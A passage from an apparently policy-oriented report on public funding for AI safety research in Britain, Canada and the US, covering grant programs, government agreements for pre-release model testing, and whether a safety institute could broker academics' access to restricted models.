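Winners own their intellectual property and give the Alignment Project a free license to use it. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and the source of the money, and advised them to ask the funder before releasing results. Some of the funders also make the models that researchers study, so applicants have reason to settle publication terms before signing.

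AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but by August it had closed applications and considered a similar program unlikely that year. It still expected to run other academic grant programs.

### Canada's C$1 million

Canada's contribution to the British-led fund pays for Canadian research projects. CIFAR committed C$1 million (about £540,000), or 2% of the £27 million total. Each of the four projects receives C$165,000 (roughly £89,000) for one year, about a fifth of the average award across the fund.

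The four awards cost C$660,000 for one year or C$1.32 million for two. Neither Brooks nor AISI, on its pages about the fund, explains why the commitment differs from these figures.

CIFAR may expect to extend only some of the projects. If two of the four received a second year, the total would be C$990,000, almost exactly the headline amount. CIFAR could also have set aside the remaining C$340,000 for compute or administration. Both explanations are guesses, so C$660,000 is the safest figure for what CIFAR has awarded.

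Canada didn't have to build its own program to give these researchers compute and expert support. They are in the same position on model access as the fund's other researchers.

### Britain's smaller grants

AISI launched its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, a few months before the Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. AISI reported that it received over a hundred applications in the first three months and changed the process after applicants asked for it to be clearer and faster.

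The fund covers alignment, safeguards against misuse, ways to keep AI systems under human control, and the resilience of infrastructure such as energy grids. UKAuthority reported that AISI promised decisions within 12 weeks. The institute also offers compute to projects case by case.

The Challenge Fund gives researchers an indirect way to reach restricted models. AISI tells applicants that it could use their research in its own tests of real models. If a professor invented a better way to detect deception, for example, AISI might apply it to an unreleased model. This would be a good use of the research, but the professor might never learn the result, because the model's developer could consider it confidential.

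AISI's first grant program selected 20 projects on "systemic" safety. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) distinguishes systemic safety, which protects society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, from model safety, which makes the models themselves less dangerous. The lack of special access to models is a smaller problem for this program, because someone studying how AI trading systems could destabilize a market, for example, may need data from banks more than access to a model's weights.

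Companies that test AI have a separate source of money, an £11 million fund for new assurance technology that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe.

### American agreements with developers

The US center's agreements with developers are broader than the early promises AISI received at Bletchley. In August 2024 the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

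The center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported. On May 5, 2026, the center signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. The administration had promised in July 2025 to work with companies to vet models for national security risks. By May 2026, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had made this vetting more urgent, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

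The new agreements cover targeted research as well as tests before and after release. Developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the center had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

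All this access goes to the center. A university researcher with a federal grant isn't a party to the agreements and would need separate permission from the company. The focus on national security makes sharing even harder, because some testing can take place in classified settings. Most academics don't have the clearance to take part, and those who do may not be able to publish their findings.

By July 2026, the Trump administration had also begun dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). If it treated universities the same way, academics might need the government's approval, as well as the developer's, to get early access to a model.

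### The US consortium and public compute

American universities can work with the center through a research consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations. Members sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST. Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it can't give its partners money. Members can help develop guidelines and test methods, but they have to fund their own work. Joining doesn't make a university a party to the center's agreements with developers.

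Academics who need compute can turn to the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024, with other federal agencies and private partners, to give researchers computing time, data, software and models. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits at the launch for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a lasting organization to run the resource.

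The resource is separate from the US center, and researchers cannot use its machines or credits to switch off a closed model's safeguards. In the American system, the science funders provide compute, while special access stays with the center's testers.

### Could an institute arrange access for academics?

A government institute could act as a broker between researchers and developers. AISI is well placed to try this because its sponsors know the projects it funds and a panel has reviewed them. Its parent department has already negotiated priority access to DeepMind's scientific tools for British researchers.

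In the simplest version, the academic would send AISI a test, and AISI's staff would run it on a restricted model and return only the results. For example, AISI could run the millions of queries needed to find a very rare failure and report just the number of failures. Alternatively, the academic could join AISI for a few months as a visiting researcher and work under the same rules as its staff.

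**Security** is the most obvious objection, because every additional person with access to a restricted model increases the risk of a leak. For this kind of concern, Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards such as temporary accounts and controlled rooms. The institute would reduce the risk further by running the test for the researcher, since the model would stay within its existing arrangement with the company.

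But the answers can be dangerous too. If the test asked for help with a biological weapon, AISI couldn't just email the transcripts to a university. It could send only the scores, but the researcher would then have trouble spotting mistakes in the test. In the international network's hacking exercise, testers searched the records of failed attempts and found faults that they could not have found from the scores alone. A visiting researcher could read the transcripts at the institute, which is a strong argument for that version of the scheme.

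Confidentiality is a harder problem. Companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards with a government institute, and they may not want a professor who advises a competitor to see them. A non-disclosure agreement could address much of this concern, as long as the parties agreed in advance on what the researcher could publish. For instance, the agreement could give the company a fixed number of days to remove details that would help an attacker, but not let it veto the conclusions.

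AISI's own access also depends on developers' goodwill, so a developer embarrassed by an academic's paper could give the institute less access. Legal powers of the kind the parliamentary committee wants would reduce that risk, at least for companies that British law can reach. They wouldn't remove pressure from the US government, which was reluctant to let even AISI see new models first and might object more strongly if AISI shared them with academics from 42 countries.

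The objection most relevant to AISI's role concerns staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They advise AISI not to become a research funder because it should concentrate on work that only it can do. By that standard, one could argue that the Alignment Project itself is a distraction.

But the same standard can also support brokering because, although many organizations can give a professor £200,000, very few can arrange access to an unreleased model. If setting up and supervising access took two weeks of staff time per project, supporting all 60 Alignment Project winners would take 120 weeks, or nearly three people's work for a year. The total could be much lower, since most of the projects probably don't need special access. The extra £120 million would make the staff time easier to afford, though AISI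 would have to find people who understand both the models and the security rules.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that test AI in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet them. The aim is to give government and private customers a list of reliable suppliers. A similar certificate for university laboratories could reassure developers that the laboratories are secure and save AISI from vetting the same laboratory for every project. Small laboratories might struggle to afford certification, so a public funder would probably have to pay for it as well as the research.
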